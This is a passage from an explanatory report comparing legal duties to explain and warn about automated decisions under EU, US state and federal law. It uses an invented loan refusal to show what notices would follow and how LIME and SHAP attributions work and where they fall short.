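California's list includes lending, but a refused loan applicant would get little from it because the state's privacy statute exempts personal data that financial institutions collect under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That exemption covers most of what a consumer gives a bank in a loan application. The rules will matter more to someone rejected by a program for a job or a flat.

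### The duties compared, and six draft notices

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | Trigger | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The controller, including a bureau whose score others follow | A solely automated decision with legal or similar effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Normally a month after a request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with effects that the person considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request; in practice probably from December 2027 |
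| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, including logic, risks and effect on the decision | On request; since November 2026 |
| Regulation B | The lender | Any refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons | 30 days from a complete application, or on request |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The deployer | An adverse outcome | An explanation | Within 30 days, from January 2027 |
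| California's rules | The business that uses the technology | A significant decision with little or no human involvement | Purpose, logic and outcome | On request, from January 2027 |

The differences are easier to see in the letters that the invented bank would have to write. Under the GDPR, if the program alone refused her, a good answer to the applicant's request might read:

> A computer program refused your loan application. It used your income (40,000 a year), the length of your credit history (three years) and the share of your credit limit in use (70 percent). A higher income and a longer history raise the score, while using more of your limit lowers it. You scored 350, and we require at least 400. With the same income and history, you would have scored 400 if you had used 45 percent of your limit. You can give us your view, challenge the result and ask a member of staff to review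 the decision.

If a loan officer decided after looking at the score, Article 86 would put the emphasis on who did what:

> A loan officer refused your application. She used a program that scores applicants on income, credit history and use of credit. It gave you 350 points, below the 400 we normally require, mainly because you use 70 percent of your credit limit. She found nothing else in your file that outweighed the low score.

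The consumer credit directive would call for the facts in the first letter, a statement of how far the score determined the decision, an offer of a review and a passage about risk. On the narrow reading of "risks", the added passage could be:

> Automated assessments can contain mistakes.

On the broad reading, it would be more like this:

> Our scores are often wrong for people with credit histories as short as yours. If you ask for a review, we will consider other evidence that you pay on time, such as rent receipts.

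Of all these letters, only this last version contains a warning.

Regulation B permits something much shorter. Leaving aside the standard paragraph on discrimination, and the further disclosures that another federal law requires when a lender uses a credit bureau's report, the bank could write:

> We are unable to approve your application. Principal reason: proportion of your credit limit in use.

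The applicant learns what to work on, but not by how much. For Colorado, the bank could send a fuller version within its 30 days:

> We refused your loan application after an automated program scored it at 350. Our minimum score for a loan is 400. The main reason for the low score was that you use 70 percent of your credit limit.

In California the bank would probably owe her no letter under the state's automated-decision rules. If its data fell outside the federal exemption, an answer to her request could run:

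> We used an automated program to decide whether to lend to you. It added points for your income and your three years of credit history, and took off points because you use 70 percent of your credit limit. Your score was 350, below our minimum of 400, so we refused the loan.

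## What the law requires users to be told about a system's failures

Most of the warnings the law requires about a system's failures are meant for the organisations that use the system, not the people it affects. Under the AI Act, a firm that supplies credit-scoring software to a bank will have to tell the bank if the scores are often wrong for people with short credit histories. It is less certain that the bank will have to tell its loan officers, and the applicant may never find out.

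### From the software firm to the bank

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include programs that score people's credit, to design them so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and contain at least the items below. The middle column shows what the firm in the loan example might write.

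| Required item | Possible entry | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | The firm's name and address | Neither explanation nor warning |
| Intended purpose | "Scores applications for consumer loans" | A description, which implies a warning against other uses |
| Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | "Less accurate for people with short credit histories" | The accuracy figure is a baseline; the circumstances are warnings |
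| Circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | "May wrongly refuse people who have recently moved here" | Warning |
| Technical means of providing information relevant to explaining the output, where applicable | "Can display the points for each feature" | Support for explanations |
| Performance for specific people or groups, when appropriate | Error rates by length of credit history | Warning, if the rates differ |
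| Input specifications or relevant information about the data sets, when appropriate | "Fitted to loans made in this country" | A description, from which an alert reader might guess a weakness |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | "A wide gap below the cutoff does not mean the refusal is certain to be right" | Either, depending on the entry; this one is a warning |
| Changes planned in advance | "We refit the weights every year" | Neither, but old warnings may expire with the old weights |
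| Human oversight measures | "Review every refusal based on a short history" | Either |
| Hardware, lifetime and maintenance | "Install updates monthly" | Neither |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | "Records each applicant's data and score" | Support for explanations |

The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, divides the technical work in a similar way. Techniques for explaining models provide the information for the items on explaining and interpreting output, while accuracy figures come from records of test runs. The guide also suggests that a record of the model's architecture helps with the item on explaining output. This seems to overstate the record's usefulness, because knowing that the model is a weighted sum doesn't explain why this applicant scored 350.

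The weakness with short histories could fall under three of the items. The item on performance for particular groups is the most obvious fit, but it applies only "when appropriate", and a firm that doesn't want to disclose the weakness might decide that disclosure isn't appropriate. The item on fundamental rights has no such qualifier, but the firm could argue that a mistaken refusal violates no right unless it amounts to discrimination. The accuracy item is the hardest to avoid because it covers any circumstance that may affect the expected accuracy, and a short history is such a circumstance whoever the borrower is.

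The accuracy item covers "known and foreseeable" circumstances, while the item on risks covers "known or foreseeable" ones. A provider might argue from the "and" that it need not disclose a weakness it could have foreseen but never discovered. That argument would not help the firm in the example, which has already compared its scores with what borrowers did.

A firm that had never made the comparison would be in a stronger position. Article 13 requires it to state the accuracy level against which it tested the system, but does not list groups to test separately. Providers must also look for bias. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, describes this duty as covering biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Length of credit history is not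 a protected trait, but it can act as a proxy for age or national origin. A firm that tested for bias on those traits might therefore find the problem, while one that looked only at overall accuracy could miss it. A regulator could still say that the weakness was foreseeable, since a firm could expect short credit records to be harder to judge.

The firm could also disclose the fact so vaguely that it is useless. "Performance may vary across customer segments" is probably true of most scoring programs, and a loan officer can do nothing with it. A useful entry would read more like this:

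> Scores are often wrong for people with short credit histories, including histories of three years. Before refusing such an applicant, ask for other evidence that they pay on time, such as rent receipts.

The Act's preamble favours the second kind. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* encourages providers to include examples of a system's limitations where appropriate, and to consider what deployers can be expected to know. It also says the information should help deployers choose the right system. To use the warning that way, the bank would need to see it before signing a contract, but Article 13 requires only that instructions "accompany" the system.

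### From the bank to the loan officer

The Act covers the loan officer in its rules on human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must deliver the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

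The last requirement is unusual because it concerns a weakness of the user. An on-screen warning that people tend to trust scores too much would satisfy it, but wouldn't help the officer identify which scores to distrust. To do that, she needs to understand the system's limitations, which is a separate requirement.

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who examine why the Act mentions automation bias, point out that the provider must enable this awareness. The provider is an odd choice in one respect, because it controls what the officer sees on the screen but not how many applications the bank expects her to process in an hour. Time pressure may lead her to accept scores, and the provider can do little about that. The duty is also only to enable awareness, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could meet it even if every officer accepted every score. Whether awareness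 makes people check more carefully is an empirical question.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, that does not apply to credit scoring. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to take measures to use the system according to its instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm's wording therefore matters. If the firm instructs officers to ask for rent receipts when a history is short, a bank that ignores this is probably breaking the law. If the firm only reports a higher error rate, it is harder to say what following the instructions would involve.

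The bank might also name a single overseer, such as its head of credit risk, and train that person thoroughly. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff and does not say that everyone who uses a high-risk system counts as an overseer, so the warning could reach the manager but not the officer who reads the scores all day. A regulator might reasonably object that a manager can't effectively oversee decisions she never sees.

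An officer who isn't an overseer can rely only on the Article 4 duty on *AI literacy*, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. It covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. The Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. According to its preamble, the old version required organisations to ensure staff were AI literate, which lawmakers considered too burdensome, particularly for smaller firms. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

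Banks must still consider the people on whom they will use the system, which gives a conscientious bank a reason to cover short credit histories in its staff training. But a general course on AI would probably be enough to comply. The Commission has to publish practical examples of compliance, which could narrow the difference between these two approaches.

Some information should also go from the bank to the provider, because the bank sees who repays. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how a system operates and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If they have reason to think that the system may create a risk, as the Act defines it, even when used correctly, they must also tell the authorities and stop using it for the time being. Banks, however, meet the monitoring requirement by complying with the financial sector's own governance rules. Whether a bank looks for errors among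 people with short credit histories may therefore depend more on its banking supervisor than on the AI Act.

The Omnibus allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but expressly does not require them to.

### From the loan officer to the applicant

Under Article 26, the bank must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about her. The bank does not have to tell her what the system tends to get wrong, and Article 13 gives her no right to a copy of the instructions for use. Article 86 would entitle her to the main elements of the decision, which don't obviously include the error rate for people like her. Her best remaining chance of learning about such errors is the consumer credit directive's reference to "risks", if courts read it broadly.

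The applicant has a stronger motive to act on the warning than anyone else in the chain. If she knew about the program's weakness with short credit histories, she could bring her rent receipts and ask for a review. A loan officer who forgets about that weakness may turn away a good borrower and never learn of it. There is still a case for warning only the officer, because the applicant can't correct the score herself, and telling every refused applicant about the program's weaknesses might cause more confusion than it cleared up.

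Australia requires organisations to inform the public directly. *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, published in September 2026 by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, covers what organisations must put in their privacy policies if they have arranged for a computer program to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The word "inform" suggests that the duty applies even if a loan officer only consults the program's score. A privacy policy could mention short histories, but it can't explain this refusal because, like a model card, it is written before anyone applies.

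### When the European duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the Act without changing their wording. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, so for now it is the only one of these duties to inform users that the bank has to meet.

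A firm that keeps selling an unchanged scoring program may never have to write Article 13 instructions for it, because of the grace period for older systems. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. A benefits office should therefore eventually get warnings that a bank with an old program might not.

The harmonised standards that the EU was waiting for are technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into specific steps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

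*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, announced the first standard written for the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its application date as 14 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. A well-organised firm is more likely to notice a problem with short histories, but this is not the standard on what to tell deployers.

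That subject belongs to a separate standard on transparency, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists under a draft number. A companion standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk and says that further guidelines will address the duties of providers and deployers. Until more of this work is finished, a firm deciding how finely to break down its error rates has little guidance beyond the words "when appropriate".

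### Colorado drops the duty to look

Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect almost a year before Article 13. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarises what a developer, the state's word for a provider, must give deployers:

- the system's intended uses, and known inappropriate or harmful ones
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
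- known limitations, risks and uses to avoid
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and human review
- information that deployers reasonably need for their own disclosures

The software firm would have to tell the bank about short histories, because they are a known limitation. If the firm had never checked, it would have nothing to disclose. The summary contains no equivalent of Europe's "foreseeable" circumstances.

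The state's 2024 act, which SB 26-189 repealed before it could take effect, would have made it harder to remain unaware of a system's failures. It required risk assessment programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law has none of these requirements. A developer that knows its program disadvantages older applicants must presumably still disclose this, since it is a known risk, but the law does not require the assessments that might have revealed the problem.

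Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed the 2024 act, and businesses also objected to it. Their objection has some merit, because an impact assessment can become a form that nobody reads. But a duty to disclose known failures works best alongside some duty to look for them, and Colorado has kept only the duty to disclose.

The new law also gives developers a reason to write warnings that are too broad. In discrimination lawsuits, developers are generally not liable when a deployer uses the system outside its intended or documented use. A cautious developer might advise against relying on the score for anyone with an unusual file. This warning would protect the developer but would not help the loan officer identify which files to check.

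Colorado combines the two kinds of information better. A person with an adverse outcome can request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must have enough information to understand both the system's material limitations and the principal factors behind its output. The refused applicant's reviewer would need to know that her credit use lowered the score and that scores for histories like hers are often wrong. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the system. European law also gives borrowers a right to review, but Article 14 provides only for the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations, and they may not be the people who review complaints.

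Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Private individuals cannot sue under the law itself. Its start date also depended on a court challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected that the challenge might continue against the replacement law.

### The doctor and the patient

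In medicine, the doctor may receive a warning about a system while the patient learns nothing about it. Suppose a hospital buys a program that checks scans for signs of cancer. The hospital is the deployer, the radiologist is the user and the patient is the affected person. If the program is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval under EU product law, it will normally count as high-risk, and Article 13 will apply to it from August 2028. The radiologists who asked "Where is it too sensitive?" could then cite Article 13 to support their request.

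Their entitlement could still change, because the Omnibus requires the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and allows it to limit the overlapping requirements. These include Articles 13 and 14, which it can limit only if the overall level of protection does not fall. It cannot limit Article 26, so the hospital would still have to follow instructions and assign trained staff.

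The AI Act entitles patients to less information than loan applicants. The duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system and the right to an explanation in Article 86 cover only the systems in Annex III. Unless the program that reads a patient's scan also falls within that annex, the Act gives her neither, even if the radiologist receives an excellent account of when the program fails. A patient has a doctor to interpret the result for her, whereas a loan applicant faces a bank whose interests differ from her own, so one could reasonably argue that the patient needs to be told less. But the doctor can't pass on a doubt about the program to a patient who doesn't know the program was used.

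Colorado's SB 26-189 exempts medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration from most of its requirements, and largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Healthcare providers must still give general notice that they use advanced technologies, but this notice does not explain decisions or warn about failures.

### A duty to explain without the evidence

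The bank may also struggle to give the explanations it owes, because the software firm, not the bank, knows how the program works and when it changed. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot argues that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped a particular result. Several suppliers may each hold part of the record, and a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

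This problem can arise even with the three-term formula. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant in spring, and the firm refits the model in summer, changing the weight on credit use from −2 to −1. In autumn she asks for an explanation. The bank runs her figures again and gets 300 + 160 + 30 − 70 = 420, a passing score. Its log contains her data and the original score of 350, but not the weights that produced it.

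With a formula this short, the bank could recover the old weights by itself. If it knows that the score was a constant plus a weighted sum of three features, it can solve for the four unknown numbers using four sufficiently different applications scored before the change. The bank could not do this for a large model that runs on a supplier's computers, and without a record of versions it might not even know that the model had changed.

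Article 13 gives the bank only limited help in explaining a decision to the applicant. The provider must describe the system's means of supplying information relevant to an explanation, but only "where applicable", which a provider could read as excusing a system that has none. The general duty to make the system transparent refers to the deployer's obligations in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a provider could argue that it need not prepare the bank to answer the applicant. The better reply is that nobody can "interpret a system's output" without some idea of what produced it, though this may not require the provider to keep last spring's model weights.

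Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months could have none left if a rejected job applicant asks for reasons a month later. Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. Keeping logs longer does not help if they never included the model version.

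The European Parliament and Council strengthened providers' access to evidence from one another. If a company takes over the role of provider, for example by substantially modifying a system, the original provider must now tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it the necessary documentation and technical access, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers on the information and access it needs. Breaches of these rules can now lead to fines. The rules do not cover ordinary deployers, so a bank that rebuilt a scoring program and became its provider could have a clearer right to the technical evidence than one that used the program as sold.

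Colorado addresses the problem more directly by requiring developers to give deployers the information they reasonably need for their disclosures. Developers can still withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. In Europe, a bank that wants to be able to explain past refusals would benefit from a contract requiring the firm that supplies its scores to keep every version of the model and record which one produced each score.

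## Measuring how much each input contributed to a decision

Most of the refusal letters in the loan example give the applicant's use of her credit limit as the main reason, and anyone can check that by hand. A bank that scores people with several hundred decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, has no formula short enough to check this way. Its analysts can instead use an attribution method, which assigns each feature a numerical share of the output, called its *feature contribution*. LIME and SHAP are the best-known attribution methods. To use either, an analyst only needs to be able to run the model. The analyst changes the inputs, observes how the output changes, and calculates the contributions from those changes.

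### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to one case.

Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 50 thousand, eight years of credit history and 40 percent of the credit limit in use, which gives a score of 500. To explain the refused applicant's 350, an analyst could apply LIME like this:

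1. Make variants of the applicant. Each variant keeps some of her three values and takes the rest from the average applicant.
2. Run the bank's model on every variant. One with her income but average history and credit use scores 460. One with her income and her history scores 410.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks as the variant becomes less like her. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from her and σ is a width that the analyst sets.
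4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the variants' scores, with a cap on how many features it may use.
5. Report the fitted coefficients as the contributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) · ( s(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the variants *z*, s(z) is the score from the bank's model, π(z) is the variant's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

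For the invented bank, the fit is perfect and gives g = 500 − 40a − 50b − 60c, where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 if the variant keeps the applicant's income, history and credit use, respectively, and 0 if it doesn't. Her income contributed −40 points, her history −50 and her credit use −60.

LIME was developed mostly on text and images, where "leaving out" a feature means deleting a word or greying out a patch. In one test, a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism correctly classified 94 percent of posts it had not seen before. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. This pattern was an accident of that collection and would not help the program classify posts from elsewhere.

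Here the explanation led to a warning only because readers already knew that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A loan officer who sees "credit history: −50" gets no such warning, because marking people down for short histories looks sensible whether or not their scores are accurate.

Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model's output changes direction sharply even for inputs close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits the model and showing the user the result.

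### SHAP: sharing out the gap

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP's central idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players should divide what they win together. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score, here 350 − 500 = −150.

To divide it, start with the average applicant and switch in the refused applicant's values one at a time. If income goes first, history second and credit use last, the score falls from 500 to 460, then to 410, then to 350. A different order could in principle give different steps, so SHAP goes through all six orders and averages the change that each feature causes. The general formula is

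φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! · (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum covers every group *A* of features that excludes feature *i*. *v(A)* is the score when the features in *A* have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *A* come before *i*.

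For a weighted sum like the bank's, the order makes no difference and the formula simplifies to weight times difference from the reference. Income contributes 4 × (40 − 50) = −40, history 10 × (3 − 8) = −50 and credit use −2 × (70 − 40) = −60, the same numbers that LIME gave.

The two methods can disagree on more complicated models. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley's division has all three of these properties: the contributions add up exactly to the gap, a feature missing from the case gets nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature counts for at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. They also found a set of weights that makes LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values.

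The proof applies only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. An analyst can replace the absent feature's value with a reference value regardless of the applicant's other data, as above, or with values typical of people who share those other data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these choices give the same answer only when the features are statistically independent.

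The choice between plain reference values and typical values matters for refusal letters. Suppose the analyst lists the applicant's age as a feature, although the formula has no term for it. Age contributes zero with plain reference values, but it can get a nonzero contribution with typical values, because knowing that someone is young makes a short credit history more likely. American credit law allows lenders to name only factors that the system scored, so an attribution based on typical values would be a poor basis for a letter.

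Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between different methods' rankings of the inputs to the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### The comparison decides the main reason

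Even if the bank uses SHAP and keeps the same model, it can get a different main reason by comparing the applicant with someone else. The "similar approved applicants" below are people the bank accepted whose histories and credit use are close to hers. The near-perfect applicant earns 100 thousand, has thirty years of history and uses no credit.

| Reference (income, history, credit use) | Reference score | Income | History | Credit use | Main reason |
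|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 8, 40) | 500 | −40 | −50 | −60 | Credit use |
| Similar approved applicants (60, 5, 60) | 470 | −80 | −20 | −20 | Income |
| Near-perfect applicant (100, 30, 0) | 1,000 | −240 | −270 | −140 | History |

Each row adds up to the gap, and each describes the same formula and the same refusal. The statement that credit use was "the only item that lowered her score" also relied on a reference, someone with no income, no history and no credit in use, who would score 300. Relative to that person, her income contributes +160, her history +30 and her credit use −140.

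These numbers are invented, but the effect also appears in a more realistic setting. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, changed it for only about 7 percent.

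One simulated applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of her credit limit. The random group also used 53 percent on average, but fewer had paid late, so late payment accounted for more than the whole gap. The similar group had all paid late at some time and used only 27 percent, so credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change in explanation was unusually large.

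Either comparison can be appropriate, depending on what the applicant wants to know. Comparing her with the average applicant makes sense if she asks why she did worse than most people, but comparing her with similar approved applicants is better if she asks why others with records like hers got a loan. An honest lender would name the comparison in its letter, which takes only a few words.

### From contributions to a letter

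In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the American bank Wells Fargo describe how a lender can turn contributions into stated reasons. They start from a model that predicts the chance of default and choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve. They then use Shapley's formula to divide the difference in predicted risk between the refused applicant and the reference applicant among the features. The features that raised the predicted risk most become the stated reasons.

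They leave the choice of reference open. They report that a common practice is to use values at or near the maximum for every feature, as in the last row of the table, but they find a middle value such as the median more reasonable. They reject LIME for this job when the refused and approved applicants are far apart, because a weighted sum that fits near one of them may not fit near the other.

A letter can't list every input, so the lender first groups related features into factors that it can name. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs this step of the Wells Fargo method: several measures of credit history may form a single factor, which gets one contribution and one place in the ranking. If the invented bank listed two reasons, the average-applicant comparison would produce:

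> Proportion of your credit limit in use. Length of credit history.

If the bank compared the applicant with similar approved applicants, the letter would list "Income" first. The bank would then have to choose whether to list history or credit use next, because both contributed −20.

Grouping inputs creates a smaller problem. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the credit limit, the balance and the percentage in use as one block, because any two of them determine the third. A large contribution from the block doesn't show whether the letter should name a high balance, a low limit or heavy use, and each suggests a different remedy.

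The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, lets lenders compare an applicant with either people who only just passed or all applicants. It accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of one of these two. A bank that preferred to compare the applicant with similar approved applicants would therefore have to show that comparing her with people who barely passed also identifies income as her main problem. The commentary doesn't require the letter to name the comparison, so she can't tell which one produced her reasons.

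### Two rules with the same contributions

Fixing a feature with a contribution of −50 may not add 50 points to the score, although people tend to read the number that way. Suppose the bank gives 100 points only if an applicant's income and credit history are both adequate. An applicant who lacks both gets 0, and the reference applicant, who has both, gets 100.

Changing the reference applicant's income to the inadequate one removes the 100 points, and then changing the history as well removes no more. If the history is changed first, that change removes all 100 points and the income change removes none. Averaging the two orders gives −50 for each feature, which matches the result of Nair and colleagues' formula for two features. Yet if the refused applicant gets a better-paid job and changes nothing else, she gains no points.

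Now change the rule so that either an adequate income or an adequate history is enough for the 100 points.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Points with neither (the refused applicant) | 0 | 0 |
| Points after repairing one | 0 | 100 |
| Points with both (the reference) | 100 | 100 |
| Contribution of income | −50 | −50 |
| Contribution of history | −50 | −50 |

Raising her income would not help at all under one rule but would solve her whole problem under the other. The contributions are identical under both rules, so nobody could tell from them which rule the bank uses.

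LIME also has trouble with the "both needed" rule. If all the variants count equally, it also gives −50 for each feature, but its simple model then predicts −25 points for the applicant, whose actual score is 0. If the analyst narrows the width so that only variants very close to her count, both contributions shrink towards zero. This correctly shows that repairing one feature alone would gain her nothing, but it would confuse an applicant who wants to know why she got no points.

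### When a contribution is an effect

In the bank's original formula, contributions can be read as the effects of changing each feature. If the applicant raised her income to the average, she would gain 40 points and reach 390, but the bank would still refuse the loan. If she cut her credit use to the average, she would gain 60 points, reach 410 and get the loan. This works because the formula is *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature.

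According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a reader has to know that SHAP values are stable before treating them this way, meaning that similar people get similar contributions. The reader also has to know that the model is additive, at least approximately and at least for people like the one in question.

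Their example is a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted the contribution of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and it rose with age. When the researchers raised only this patient's age, the predicted risk went down, although a doctor would naturally conclude from the plot that the model predicts more risk for older patients. The contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot of age's contribution alone doesn't show this. In another plot, some patients had positive contributions and others of nearly the same age had negative ones, so one patient's contribution couldn't be used to infer another's.

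Günther and colleagues also proved a result that a provider could use as a test. Within a group of similar people, the provider would measure how much each feature's contribution varies among people who have the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for each of the *d* features, an additive model can reproduce the original model within the group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

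With three features and contributions that are typically off by 2 points, ε is 4 and the bound is 9 × 4 = 36, which means a typical error of at most 6 points on the score. That is tolerable. With twenty features, the same ε gives a bound of 1,600, or 40 points, which is most of what the applicant still needs to get a loan. The real error may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer guarantees that. The researchers want providers to run such checks and give readers the results with the explanation, on what they call an explanation card.

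A contribution that passes these tests still measures only an input's effect on the score. Choosing the reference group or averaging method more carefully cannot turn contributions into a warning about AI failures, because the calculation does not depend on who repaid.

### What an explanation rules out

The two rules with identical contributions are a simple example of a general result. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked what a person can safely conclude about a model from an explanation of one prediction.

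Before the applicant gets an explanation, she knows that the bank's model gives her a score of 350. When she learns how much each input contributed, she can rule out every model that would have produced different contributions. To test whether this also narrows down how the bank's model could treat other people, we can draw some people at random and list every combination of scores that a model giving her 350 could assign them. We then make a second list using only the models that also match her explanation. The explanation is *uninformative* if the two lists are the same for practically every draw, however many people are in it.

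For decision trees of unlimited depth, Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP explanations are always uninformative in this sense. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and the outputs for people who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can isolate anyone who shares no exact value with her in a tiny region and give them any score without changing her SHAP values. Explanations for any finite number of people don't help either, since the tree can still change other people's scores without changing any of those explanations. The result holds even for additive models if each term can be a tree of unlimited depth.

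Limiting a tree's depth limits how many different outputs it can give. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions and so at most eight different outputs, which means the explanation rules out some possible patterns of outputs.

How much the contributions reveal therefore depends on what the recipient knows about the type of model. If the refused applicant knows that the bank uses a weighted sum, and that the average applicant has the values 50, 8 and 40, she can work out the entire formula from her three contributions and her score. The weight on income is −40 ÷ (40 − 50) = 4, the weight on history is −50 ÷ (3 − 8) = 10, and the weight on credit use is −60 ÷ (70 − 40) = −2. Given her score of 350, the constant must be 300. If she knows nothing about the type of model, she can't use the same three contributions to predict anyone else's score, or her own score next year.

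This theorem has limits. It only addresses whether an explanation can rule out models with certainty. An explanation might well make some models much less likely without excluding them, a possibility that Günther and colleagues leave to future research. The theorem also assumes that the data are continuous, so that two random people never share an exact value. But thousands of real applicants have exactly three years of history, and the proof doesn't carry over directly to data that coarse. The researchers also say that explanations remain useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

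An explanation could also pass the test, and so count as informative, while ruling out almost nothing of interest, because a tree of depth 30 has room for about a billion regions. If a bank wants the contributions it reports to support conclusions about what would happen next time, it has to add information about the model, such as how simple it is or how far the contributions hold for similar people.

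### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Providers and deployers still have to choose a method, and the AI Act doesn't name one. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten explainable AI (XAI) methods that work on any type of model, to help with that choice.

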